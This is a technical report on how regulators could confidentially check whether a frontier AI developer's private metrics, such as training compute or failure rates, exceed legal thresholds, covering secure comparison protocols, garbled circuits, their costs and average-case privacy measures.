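# Confidential threshold checks of frontier AI models: secure comparison and average-case privacy

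## What a threshold check asks, and who holds which number

A threshold check is a procedure that lets a regulator learn whether a company's private number exceeds a limit, without learning anything else about the number. In advanced AI regulation, this is usually a number that only a model's developer can measure, such as how much computation went into training the model or how often the model complies with a dangerous request. The regulator needs to know whether the number exceeds the limit, but the developer would rather keep the number private.

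Suppose a developer has trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a state law covers models above 10²⁶. The state wants to know whether its law applies. The developer fears that competitors could use the exact figure and the model's public test scores to work out how much it spent and how efficiently it turns computation into ability. An answer of "no" is enough for the state, and competitors who hear it learn only that the figure is no higher than 10²⁶.

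How outsiders should learn about such figures is now a practical question. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such auditors have deep access to non-public information and publish summaries or redacted reports. A threshold check discloses only a single bit, which is about as little as a redacted report could reveal.

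### Which numbers, and which limits

In this report, the developer's private number is called the metric. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the metric with the firmest legal limits. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act, gives the EU's limit. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's Senate Bill 53 in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's limit. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

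New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law. In Congress, the lowest tier of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act also started at 10²⁶ operations. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two higher tiers, one for at least $1 billion in AI development spending with revenue above $50 million, and one for at least $10 billion in spending with revenue above $5 billion. Trahan has since revised the bill.

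A second kind of metric is a capability score, such as the share of virus engineering questions that a model answers correctly. Legislators have mostly left developers to set the limits for these metrics. Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* states only that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold. Many developers state their limits in words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which no comparison protocol can use.

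The developer xAI once set numerical limits on failure rates, which measure how often a model does what it should not. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's 2025 criteria, under which the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the section on accepting risk contains no numerical limit and refers to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". So today a threshold check has a clear legal limit to test against mainly when the metric is compute. For capability scores and failure rates, someone would first have to set a number and keep to it.

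Developers have several reasons to withhold the values. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Senate Bill 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it keeps the unredacted version for five years. A compute figure is a trade secret, and according to JD Supra, a legal news service, few companies have publicly disclosed passing 10²⁶ operations. An attacker can use a failure rate to identify the weakest safeguard.

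Developers don't always keep these rates secret, though. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an unflattering violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, and a success rate of 0.33 for attacks on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The LessWrong post, by contrast, criticizes xAI for not saying whether it had met its published 1-in-20 limit. Fear of revealing the exact rate can't explain that omission, since xAI could have answered yes or no without giving the rate.

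### The millionaires' problem and its vocabulary

The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the abstract version of the question in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other how much they own. If they had a friend they both trusted, each could tell the friend their figure, and the friend would announce who is richer and forget the figures. Yao asked whether the two could get the same result just by exchanging messages with each other, and they can. Cryptographers call a procedure for this a secure comparison. It lets two parties learn which of their private numbers is larger and, ideally, nothing else.

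A protocol's transcript is all the messages the parties exchange during one run. A run produces two kinds of leakage, which are important to distinguish.

Output leakage is what the yes-or-no answer alone reveals about the metric. If the metric is a failure rate in whole percentage points, from 0 to 100, and the limit is 5, a regulator with no other information starts with 101 candidate values. An answer of "does not exceed" leaves 6 of them (0 to 5), and "exceeds" leaves 95. No protocol can prevent this leakage, because the purpose of the check is to deliver the answer.

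Transcript leakage is what the messages reveal beyond the answer. If the answer alone leaves 6 possible rates, and the regulator can work out from the messages that the rate is either 4 or 5, the protocol has leaked enough to cut the candidates from 6 to 2. A perfect secure comparison has no transcript leakage.

A protocol's guarantees depend on how the parties behave. An honest-but-curious party follows every step but studies the messages afterwards for information. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending malformed messages or quitting once it learns the result. Neither term covers a party that follows every step but enters a false number. If one of the millionaires lies about their bank balance, the result can be worthless even though both followed the protocol.

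### Four arrangements of the numbers

In Yao's millionaires' problem, each of the two parties holds one secret number. That may not be true of a regulator and a developer, and whether they need a secure comparison depends on who holds which number.

| Case | One party's secret | The other party's secret | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public threshold | Developer: the metric | None | Training compute against 10²⁶ operations |
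| Secret threshold | Developer: the metric | Regulator: the threshold | A failure rate against an unannounced trigger for inspection |
| Split metric | Developer: the model's outputs | Regulator: the correct answers | A score on a classified test |
| Two developers | First developer: its metric | Second developer: its metric | Whether one company's model has caught up with another's |

When the threshold is public, the millionaires' problem does not arise. The developer knows its own metric and can look up the limit in the statute, so it can compare the two privately and send the regulator one bit. The transcript contains only the answer, so transcript leakage is zero for every possible value of the metric. No cryptographic protocol could do better, since any protocol has to deliver at least the answer.

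EU law already works roughly this way. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it, so a notification amounts to a "yes" and silence to a "no". According to Recital 112 of the Act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the limit because they allocate computing resources well in advance.

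The remaining difficulty is checking whether the bit is true. Article 52 requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so a "yes" comes with evidence and reveals more than one bit. No evidence accompanies a "no", although a false "no" is the lie a regulator has most reason to fear. If the Commission finds out about an unreported model, it can designate the model itself.

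A secure comparison would not stop a developer from lying. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and is willing to send a false "no" can just as easily enter 7 × 10²⁵ into a cryptographic protocol. The regulator needs proof, or an inspection, that ties the answer to the real training run. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on Senate Bill 53, describes a similar division of labour in California, where companies disclose and government bodies have the power to check. The bill also directs the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

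Every legal threshold given above is public, so under the rules now in force, the comparison can be kept private without cryptography.

**Secret threshold.** A regulator would hide its limit mainly to prevent gaming. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry a public cut-off tempts companies to stay just below 10²⁶ operations. A developer that knows the limit can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ and escape the law with a model that is hardly less capable. Failure rates are even easier to manipulate. If the limit is 5% and a first measurement gives 6%, the developer can patch the particular prompts that failed until the rate falls to 4.9%. A developer that does not know the limit has to guess how low its failure rate must be, so its safest option is to improve the model. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit criteria protected against gaming.

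Before announcing a new limit, a regulator might also want to know which developers it would cover. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a Commerce Department official raise the federal thresholds.

However, a hidden threshold is a poor basis for a legal duty, because people have to be able to find out whether a law binds them. Senate Bill 53 requires the yearly review to consider whether a developer can tell, before it begins to train a model, whether the definition will cover it. A hidden threshold suits decisions about where to look more closely, such as which of several models an inspector should examine first.

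When a regulator's threshold is secret, neither side can do the comparison alone, because the regulator won't send its threshold and the developer won't send its metric. This is Yao's millionaires' problem. The output now leaks information about each side's number to the other. For example, if a developer's model has a failure rate of 4% and the result is "does not exceed", the developer learns that the threshold is at least 4%.

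A **split metric** has not been computed when the check begins, because each side holds part of the data needed to compute it. For example, a government may have a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on weapons design and refuse to release the correct answers. The developer has run its model on the questions but will not release the 1,000 outputs. To find the score without revealing the answers or the outputs, the two must jointly check 1,000 pairs for a match, add up the matches, and compare the total with the limit. The comparison is the smallest of these steps. If the outputs are essays or computer code, the joint computation must also include the grading, which takes far more work than checking whether two letters match.

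Developers can get around this by using a stand-in test that resembles the secret one. xAI's 2026 framework lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods. With a proxy, the developer can hold both the outputs and the answers, so it can compute the score by itself. This turns the split metric into an ordinary private metric, but the proxy may not measure the same thing as the secret test.

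**Two developers.** The last arrangement is the closest to Yao's original, with two companies in place of the two millionaires. It arises because "frontier" is a relative term. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any system no more than a year behind the best one available, so whether a company qualifies depends on how good its competitors' models are. The California review similarly aims to keep the legal definition on frontier models as the frontier moves. A company may have an unreleased model whose scores it would hide even more carefully from a rival than from a regulator.

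If both companies trust the regulator with their figures, the regulator can compare the numbers itself. A secure comparison is worth using only when the companies lack that trust or have no common regulator, as with companies in rival countries.

Some rules that look like comparisons between two secrets are checks against a public threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a federal body require companies to specify and keep to bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Checking such a bound means comparing a new model's score with an older model's, but the same developer holds both scores. Once the regulator knows the bound, the developer only needs to report one bit, which is whether the growth stayed within it.

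### The argument for accepting a small leak

A comparison problem therefore remains when the threshold is secret or the developers are rivals, and computing a split metric ends with one. In these situations, someone might argue as follows for a protocol that uses fewer resources. A cryptographic comparison hides everything except the answer, whatever the two numbers are, but this strict guarantee takes a lot of resources. A plain exchange of messages takes very few but leaks something. If both sides know how such numbers are usually distributed, they can work out how much the plain exchange will leak on average, and if the average is low, they can do without the cryptography.

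In a toy version of a threshold check, two parties each hold a number from 000 to 999 and want to learn whose is larger. They both read out their first digit, stop if the digits differ, and otherwise go on to the next. When the numbers are independent and uniformly random, nine pairs in ten stop after one digit, so each party usually reveals only its first digit. Only one pair in a hundred reaches the last digit. A party holding 731 reveals only the 7 if the other holds 268, but reveals its whole number if the other holds 734.

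To carry over from random digits to the regulation of AI, the argument needs five premises.

1. *A yes-or-no answer is enough.* The regulator can act on one bit. If it also needs to know how far a model is over the limit, or can simply demand the figure by law, it has little use for the protocol.

2. *The comparison is the costly part.* If most of the expense lies in measuring the metric, or in proving that it is genuine, a cheaper comparison saves next to nothing.

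3. *Metrics behave like draws from a distribution that both sides know.* An average has no meaning without probabilities to weight it by. The toy calculation used uniform random numbers, whereas a developer that aims for a point just below a limit is choosing its number.

4. *Leakage that is small on average is acceptable.* The average spreads over all pairs of numbers, but each developer has only one metric. The party with 731 that meets 734 gets no comfort from the 99 pairs in a hundred that stopped earlier.

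5. *Both sides follow the protocol and enter true numbers.* This is really two assumptions. The first is that both parties are at worst honest-but-curious. The second is that the numbers they enter are the real ones, and the public-threshold case has already shown how much can depend on that even when there is no protocol to follow.

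## How a cryptographic comparison works and what it costs

The second of the five premises is the easiest to check, because cryptographers have published detailed figures for the computation and communication that secure comparisons require. Secure comparisons use these resources to provide a precisely defined guarantee, and a protocol that used less would have to weaken that guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

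It is hard to define what it means for messages to reveal nothing, because the regulator may already know a good deal about the developer's metric and is supposed to learn the answer. Cryptographers therefore ask whether the messages could be forged. Suppose someone who never saw the protocol run is given only the regulator's own number and the final answer, and tries to forge a record of everything the regulator saw. If a convincing forgery is always possible, the real messages gave the regulator nothing it couldn't have produced from its number and the answer.

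Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, sets out the formal version for honest-but-curious parties. A party's view consists of its input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. Say the developer holds x and the regulator holds y. The protocol protects the developer if there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that takes only y and the answer and produces a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one. For every such test D, which outputs 0 or 1, the difference

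|Pr[D(fake view) = 1] − Pr[D(real view) = 1]|

has to be negligible. That means that as the encryption keys get longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length. A second simulator, which receives x and the answer, has to exist for the regulator's protection.

The condition requires a single bound on the difference to hold for every pair of inputs x and y. This limit on transcript leakage is a form of worst-case privacy. A developer whose metric is one unit below the threshold gets the same protection as one far below it, and nobody needs to know how metrics are distributed.

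The toy digit-reading exchange fails this test even when it stops at the first digit, which is the best case for privacy. Suppose one party holds 268 and the other holds 731. The first party learns that the other number starts with 7. A simulator given only 268 and the fact that the other number is larger can't determine whether that digit should be a 7, a 3 or a 9, so most of its forgeries would be wrong.

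The guarantee holds only against observers with bounded computing power, so a party that kept the transcript could later recover the other number if someone broke the underlying encryption. It also covers only honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Lindell calls this a very weak attacker model and warns that a party may be able to break some protocols completely just by choosing its "random" numbers non-randomly.

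### From a list of fortunes to a circuit

Tassa and Yanai, in *The Multiple Millionaires' Problem*, credit Yao's 1982 paper with the first protocol for computing on private inputs. In Yao's example, two millionaires with fortunes between 1 and 10 million want to know who is richer. The first sends the second a list of ten disguised numbers, one for each possible fortune, after altering every entry for a fortune larger than their own. The second can check only the entry for their own fortune, which has been altered only if the second is richer.

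A list of ten entries is manageable, but the list needs one entry for every possible value, so its length doubles with each additional bit. For 32-bit numbers, it would have about 4.3 billion entries. Modern methods would have the same problem if they looked up the result of a whole comparison in one table. According to *TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026), that would take 2³² messages for 32-bit numbers.

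A 32-bit number is enough for most threshold checks. An exact count of 10²⁶ operations takes 87 bits, but no regulator needs that precision. In units of 10¹⁸ operations, 32 bits can represent counts up to 4.3 × 10²⁷, well above the legal limits. A failure rate in whole percentage points fits into 7 bits.

To avoid the long list, the parties compare their numbers one bit at a time and keep the intermediate results hidden. They start at the lowest bit with a provisional verdict of 0, meaning "does not exceed", and work up to the highest. At each position, they keep the verdict if the developer's bit and the regulator's bit are the same, and otherwise replace it with the developer's bit.

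Suppose the developer's failure rate is 6%, or 110 in binary, and the regulator's secret threshold is 5%, or 101. The lowest bits are 0 and 1, so the verdict becomes 0. The middle bits are 1 and 0, so the verdict becomes 1. The top bits are both 1, so the verdict stays at 1, which means the rate exceeds the threshold.

In a logic circuit, each step needs a few XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, and a single AND gate, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If c is the verdict so far and x and y are the two bits, the new verdict is

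x XOR ((x XOR c) AND (y XOR c)).

Comparing two 32-bit numbers therefore takes 32 AND gates. The number of AND gates matters because XOR gates require no encryption.

### Running the circuit without seeing inside it

A garbled circuit is an encrypted circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing the intermediate values. In this example, the developer prepares it and the regulator evaluates it.

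The developer first picks two random 128-bit strings, called labels, for each wire in the circuit. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only the developer knows which is which.

In the original construction, the developer then makes a four-row table for each gate, with one row per combination of inputs. Each row contains the label for the correct output, encrypted with the two input labels for that row. The developer shuffles the rows and sends the tables to the regulator. Someone who holds one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one row, and gets an output label that looks as random as any other.

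To use the tables, the regulator needs a label for every input bit. The developer sends the labels for the bits of its own number, which look like random strings to the regulator.

Getting the regulator the labels for its own bits is harder. If the regulator asked the developer for them, it would reveal its threshold. If the developer sent both labels for every bit, the regulator could rerun the circuit with different thresholds until it had worked out the metric. Cryptographers solve this with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two strings and a receiver picks one. The receiver learns nothing about the other string, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver picked.

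A simple version works if both parties follow the rules. The receiver sends two public encryption keys but has the private key for only one of them. The sender can't tell which one. It encrypts the first string with the first key and the second string with the second key, so the receiver can decrypt only one string. The regulator, as the receiver, does this once for each bit of its threshold.

Once the regulator has all the input labels, it evaluates the circuit gate by gate and gets one label for the last wire, which carries the verdict. The developer has told the regulator which label on that wire means "exceeds", so the regulator can read the answer and pass it on.

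A simulator could forge the regulator's view by preparing a fake circuit that produces the known answer whatever the inputs are. The regulator can open only one row in each table, and the other rows look like noise, so it couldn't tell the fake circuit from a real one. The regulator also works through all 32 AND gates on every run, so it can't infer from the length of the exchange where the two numbers first differ.

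Researchers have since made the tables much smaller. A technique called free XOR removes the tables for XOR gates. The developer chooses the labels so that the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret string, and the regulator can then get the right output label by XORing the two input labels it holds.

AND gates still need tables, but Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, cut these from the original four ciphertexts to two while keeping XOR free. Their half-gates construction uses a random bit r, chosen by the party that prepares the circuit, to rewrite the gate:

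a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b)).

The preparing party knows r, which is an input to the first AND. The evaluating party learns r XOR b, which is an input to the second. This reveals nothing about b because r is random. An AND gate needs only one ciphertext when one party knows an input, so the whole gate, made of these two ANDs, needs two.

Each AND gate takes two 16-byte ciphertexts, or 32 bytes, so the 32 gates of a comparison take 1,024 bytes (1 kilobyte). Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme of the kind then known could use fewer than two ciphertexts per AND gate. Rosulek and Roy later got below that limit in *Three Halves Make a Whole?* by splitting each label in half. At the usual key length, their method needs 197 bits per gate instead of 256, so the 32 gates would take 788 bytes.

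In addition to the gates, the parties have to send the input labels. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) puts the total for a garbled comparison of 32-bit numbers at 16,384 bits, or 2 kilobytes, which is consistent with the 32 oblivious transfers taking about 32 bytes each. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent measurements, in which 10,000 garbled comparisons took 14.82 megabytes, or about 1.5 kilobytes each. An estimate of 1 kilobyte is therefore right for the gates alone, but a complete comparison takes between 1.5 and 2 kilobytes.

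### Comparing in blocks

Many current systems for private machine learning use a method that Rathee and colleagues developed from earlier work. It sends less data than a garbled circuit but takes more rounds of messages.

The method first cuts both numbers into short chunks, for instance eight chunks of 4 bits. If each number is split into a high part and a low part, the first number is smaller exactly when its high part is smaller, or when the high parts are equal and its low part is smaller. The parties can therefore compare each pair of chunks separately, as long as they find out both whether the first chunk is smaller and whether the two are equal.

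For each pair, the two parties use an oblivious transfer with 16 options instead of two. The sender writes down the correct pair of answers for each of the 16 possible values of the receiver's chunk. It then flips the answers or leaves them alone, according to random bits it keeps secret. The receiver picks the entry for its own chunk and gets the true answers scrambled by those bits. For each answer, each party now holds one bit that is random on its own, and XORing the two bits gives the answer.

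The parties then merge the results in a tree, from eight chunks to four, two and one. Each merge applies the rule about high and low parts, and needs one or two AND operations on bits that neither party can see. Each AND uses up random bits that the parties prepared in advance in matching halves, and requires them to exchange a few correction bits. The parties combine their halves of the result only at the end, when they read it.

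Suppose one party holds the 8-bit number 0110 1001 (105) and the other holds 0110 1100 (108), each split into two 4-bit chunks. The high chunks are equal and 105 has the smaller low chunk, so 105 is the smaller number. Neither party learns that the high chunks are equal, because each holds only a scrambled half of that result. Both would have seen it in the digit-reading exchange.

For 32-bit numbers in 4-bit chunks, Rathee and colleagues' formulas give a total of 3,844 bits, with 2,288 for comparing the chunks and 1,556 for merging the results. That is less than a quarter of their figure for a garbled circuit. With 7-bit chunks the total falls to 2,930 bits, but each transfer then has 128 options and takes more computation. Rathee and colleagues count five rounds of messages for either chunk size and two for the garbled circuit. Lu and colleagues count rounds differently and get nine for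 the same method.

*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) reduces the data further by shrinking the chunks to single bits, for which the equality test requires no communication. Each comparison then takes less than 8 bits of communication per bit of input, or under 32 bytes for a 32-bit number. In the version that sends the least data, the parties merge the bits one after another instead of in a tree, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the numbers' length.

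### Time, and when the parties spend it

Protocols often split their work into two phases. In preprocessing, the parties prepare random material that doesn't depend on their numbers. In the online phase, they use up this material to compute the answer. Measuring only the online phase can make a protocol look extremely fast.

Lu and colleagues tested several protocols on the same server, all secure against honest-but-curious parties. They simulated a local network with a 0.01-millisecond round trip, and a slow long-distance connection with a 100-millisecond round trip and a capacity of 10 megabits per second. Their own protocol finds the highest bit at which the two numbers differ, without revealing its position to either party, and needs three online rounds. ABY is an older framework that combines several techniques. The times below are in milliseconds for a batch of 100 comparisons of 32-bit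 numbers.

| Protocol | Local: preprocessing | Local: online | Long-distance: preprocessing | Long-distance: online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled circuit | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 836 |
| ABY | 10.3 | 6.3 | 626 | 417 |
| New three-round protocol | 108 | 0.6 | 2,546 | 402 |

The new protocol has the fastest online phase on both networks. Over both phases, however, it takes about 70 times as long as the garbled circuit on the local network and more than three times as long on the long-distance one. It also sends about four times as much data. Lu and colleagues justify this for applications that need answers in real time and can do the preprocessing while otherwise idle. A regulator that checks a metric once a quarter doesn't need real-time answers, so it should compare the totals for both phases, where a technique from 2015 does best.

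In some protocols, preparation takes an even larger share of the time. Lu and colleagues also tested function secret sharing, in which two parties use matching keys to compute their halves of the answer with almost no communication. For 100 comparisons of 16-bit numbers on the local network, preparing the keys took 4.6 seconds and the online phase took under a millisecond. They found preparing the keys almost infeasible for 32-bit numbers.

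Preprocessing takes a lot of work because the parties don't trust each other to supply the random material. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, write that it can take dozens of times as much work as the online phase. They use a dealer, an outside party that distributes the random material, then takes no further part and never sees the numbers. Their comparisons ran between 1.79 and 19.4 times as fast as those of existing frameworks, with the largest gains for small batches on slow networks. The two parties have to trust the dealer not to collude with either of them, but this takes less trust than letting someone see the numbers.

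None of these tests timed a single comparison. The smallest batch in Lu and colleagues' tests is 100 comparisons, and the average time per comparison is lower in a batch than for one comparison alone, mainly because of oblivious transfer. Oblivious transfer relies on public-key encryption, which is slow, so protocols usually run 128 transfers that way and then use much faster operations to extend them into as many more as they need. One comparison of 32-bit numbers needs only 32 transfers, so the parties could run them all with public-key encryption and would gain nothing from extending them.

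Still, the batch times give a good idea of the upper limit for one comparison, which shouldn't take longer than 100 of them. On the slow connection, 100 garbled comparisons took less than a second. Most of that time was probably spent waiting for messages to arrive, since sending 2 kilobytes at 10 megabits per second takes less than 2 milliseconds, while each round trip takes 100 milliseconds.

The bisection protocol, which is the digit-reading exchange done in binary, would send at most 64 bits for the same comparison, 256 times less than a garbled circuit. But this saves only about 2 kilobytes and at most a second or so per check, so the second premise is false for a single comparison of two numbers that the parties already have.

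### Why researchers call comparison a bottleneck

The literature on secure computation can make comparison seem slow. *Efficient Secure Comparison Protocols* (Couteau, 2016) calls it "often a major bottleneck", and almost every later paper on the subject says something similar.

Secure comparison takes more work than addition or multiplication. When two parties each hold one share of a secret number, and the shares add up to that number, they can add it to another number shared the same way without exchanging messages, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplication takes a little communication. To compare two numbers, the parties have to break them into bits, which ordinary arithmetic doesn't help with.

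The other part is the number of comparisons. Most of this research aims at private machine learning, in which a user gets a prediction from a company's neural network without showing the company the input or seeing the network's parameters. Neural networks require many comparisons. ReLU, a very common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, and doing that in secret requires the parties to compare a hidden number with zero each time.

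Balla timed three existing systems running SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on a single image. Comparisons took 61% to 76% of the running time, and in two of the systems they took 140 seconds. Balla's figures for a similar method imply about 13 microseconds per comparison when the parties run thousands together, so roughly ten million comparisons would take 140 seconds.

The same operation can therefore be a bottleneck in one setting and need almost no resources in another. A regulator that checked 100 different metrics at one developer would need only 100 comparisons, the smallest batch in Lu and colleagues' tests. The machine-learning figures would become relevant if the parties had to run a whole model under encryption to obtain the metric, but the extra computation would then come from measuring the metric rather than comparing it with the threshold.

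Overhead also depends on the hardware and network. Li and colleagues write that the blockwise method's overhead is often moderate on ordinary computers or phones with a fast network. It becomes a serious problem on devices with little memory and poor connections, such as wearables and sensors. They found that the part of a neural network that depends on comparisons ran about nine times slower on these devices. AI developers and government agencies are not short of memory or bandwidth.

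### The price of security against malicious parties

All the times so far assume honest-but-curious parties. A malicious developer could prepare the wrong circuit, for example one that outputs the top bit of the regulator's threshold instead of the result of the comparison. The tables would look just as random, so the regulator would evaluate them and report the result as the verdict. The developer would then learn that bit of the threshold.

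In one older defence, the developer prepares many copies of the circuit. The regulator picks some at random, has the developer open them for inspection, and uses the rest for the comparison. This is effective, but it multiplies the work by the number of copies. Newer protocols build checks into a single circuit so that the evaluating party can detect an incorrect table.

The second approach now requires little extra data. Cui, Wang and colleagues present two such protocols in *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*. At the usual key length, one sends 261 bits per AND gate in the more heavily used direction, compared with 256 for half-gates against honest-but-curious parties. The other sends 301 bits per gate in both directions combined, if a chance of about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) that cheating goes unnoticed is acceptable. For a comparison with 32 gates,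 this protocol sends about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 1 kilobyte for half-gates.

These are averages over large circuits, and a circuit with only 32 gates would have more fixed overhead per gate. Extra rounds of messages can also add time. *Non-Interactive Secure Computation with Constant Communication Overhead* (Ishai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that avoids these rounds. It protects against malicious parties with no more interaction than Yao's protocol, if the parties have set up random oblivious transfers beforehand. It requires at most a constant factor more communication than Yao's, however large the circuit is. The size of that factor hardly matters for a circuit as small as a comparison, because even if it were 100, comparing two 32-bit numbers would take about 200 kilobytes, which the slow connection in Lu and colleagues' tests could carry in less than a fifth of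 a second.

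## Worst-case and average-case leakage without cryptography

A single comparison already takes few resources with a garbled circuit, so the bisection protocol can't save much. It could still appeal because it is simple enough for two officials to run over the phone. Whether they should depends on how much it leaks, which varies greatly with the two numbers.

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2009), in *Approximate Privacy*, developed a way to measure this. They began with auctions, where bidders would like the auctioneer to learn who won and at what price, but nothing else. If the auctioneer learns that a bidder would have paid $6 for a headset that sold for $3, the auctioneer can set a minimum price of $5 next time. They argue that privacy should often be one design goal alongside others, such as simplicity and low communication, and that designers can trade these off only if they can quantify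 privacy. They also accept that some situations demand perfect privacy, and that cryptography may then be the only choice.

### The table of input pairs

Their framework starts from a table with one row for every number the developer might hold and one column for every number the regulator might hold. Each cell contains the answer for that pair. The table below uses a scale from 0 to 3, and "yes" means that the developer's score exceeds the regulator's threshold. Two cells have the same letter if the bisection protocol produces the same transcript for both.

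| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0 | no (a) | no (b) | no (c) | no (c) |
| Score 1 | yes (d) | no (e) | no (c) | no (c) |
| Score 2 | yes (f) | yes (f) | no (g) | no (h) |
| Score 3 | yes (f) | yes (f) | yes (i) | no (j) |

Someone who hears only the answer can narrow the pair down to the 6 "yes" cells or the 10 "no" cells. Feigenbaum and colleagues call these two sets the ideal regions, because a perfectly private protocol would reveal only which set contains the pair. Someone who sees the whole transcript can narrow the pair down to the cells that share a letter. If the score is 1 and the threshold is 3, the answer leaves 10 possible cells and the transcript leaves only the 4 marked c.

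The cells that share a transcript always form a rectangle, though its rows and columns need not be adjacent. Each party chooses its messages knowing only its own number and the messages so far, so a message from the developer can rule out only whole rows, and a message from the regulator can rule out only whole columns. If a score of 0 with a threshold of 2 gives the same transcript as a score of 1 with a threshold of 3, then a score of 0 with a threshold of 3 must give that transcript too.

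The "yes" cells form a staircase, which no single rectangle can cover exactly, so a protocol has to cut it into several rectangles. Each cut leaks information through the transcript.

### The privacy-approximation ratio

The privacy-approximation ratio, or PAR, measures how finely a protocol cuts the regions. For a given pair of numbers, it is

(number of possibilities left by the answer alone) ÷ (number of possibilities left by the transcript).

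A ratio of 1 means no transcript leakage. A ratio of 10 means the messages ruled out nine-tenths of the possibilities that the answer had left open.

The possibilities depend on the observer. An eavesdropper knows neither the score nor the threshold, so the possibilities are cells of the whole table. Feigenbaum and colleagues call this version of the ratio objective. For a score of 1 and a threshold of 3, it is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5.

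The regulator knows its own threshold, so it only considers one column. With a threshold of 3, the answer "no" leaves all four scores possible, while the transcript leaves only two (0 and 1), for a ratio of 2. Similarly, the developer only considers the row for its own score. This version is called subjective and measures what the parties learn about each other.

Each version of the PAR has a worst-case and an average-case form. A protocol's worst-case PAR is the highest ratio for any pair of numbers. Its average-case PAR is the expected ratio when the pair is drawn from a stated probability distribution. Where the regulator and the developer learn different amounts, the subjective PAR is the larger of their two ratios.

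The ratio measures how many possibilities there are, not how far apart they are. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that a bidder may feel differently about revealing a bid between 5 and 15 than about revealing one between 995 and 1,005, although both ranges contain 11 bids. Spacing matters for training compute too. If the unit is 10¹⁸ operations, a million remaining candidates span 10²⁴ operations. For a model trained with about 10²⁶ operations, that range reveals the training compute to within about 1%, which is probably all a competitor would want to know.

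### Why plain messages fail in the worst case

Two parties cannot compare their secret numbers with perfect privacy by exchanging plain messages. Feigenbaum and colleagues credit this result to Eyal Kushilevitz. To see why, suppose the regulator's threshold is at the top of the scale. No score can exceed it, so the answer is always "no" and the regulator should learn nothing about the score. But if the developer speaks first and its message depends on its score, the regulator does learn something about it.

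The regulator can't safely speak first either. A developer with a score of 0 can't exceed any threshold, so it learns nothing about the regulator's threshold from the answer. Any informative message from the regulator would therefore leak information to that developer. One party has to send the first informative message, so every protocol leaks for at least one pair of numbers.

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that every deterministic protocol (one in which the parties never choose messages at random) has a large leak in the worst case. For k-bit numbers, the worst-case subjective PAR is at least 2^(k/2), which is 65,536 for 32-bit numbers.

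Their proof follows a run in which both parties keep answering as if they held 0. A shortened version goes like this:

1. Suppose both numbers are 0, so the answer is "no". When the run ends, the transcript must rule out every metric above 0, because any of those would exceed a threshold of 0 and make the answer "yes". The developer has therefore revealed its number exactly.

2. The transcript may still allow several thresholds. Call the highest of them m. A regulator holding m would have seen the same messages, and would also have learned that the metric is exactly 0. The answer alone would have left it m + 1 candidates, from 0 to m, so the ratio for this regulator is m + 1.

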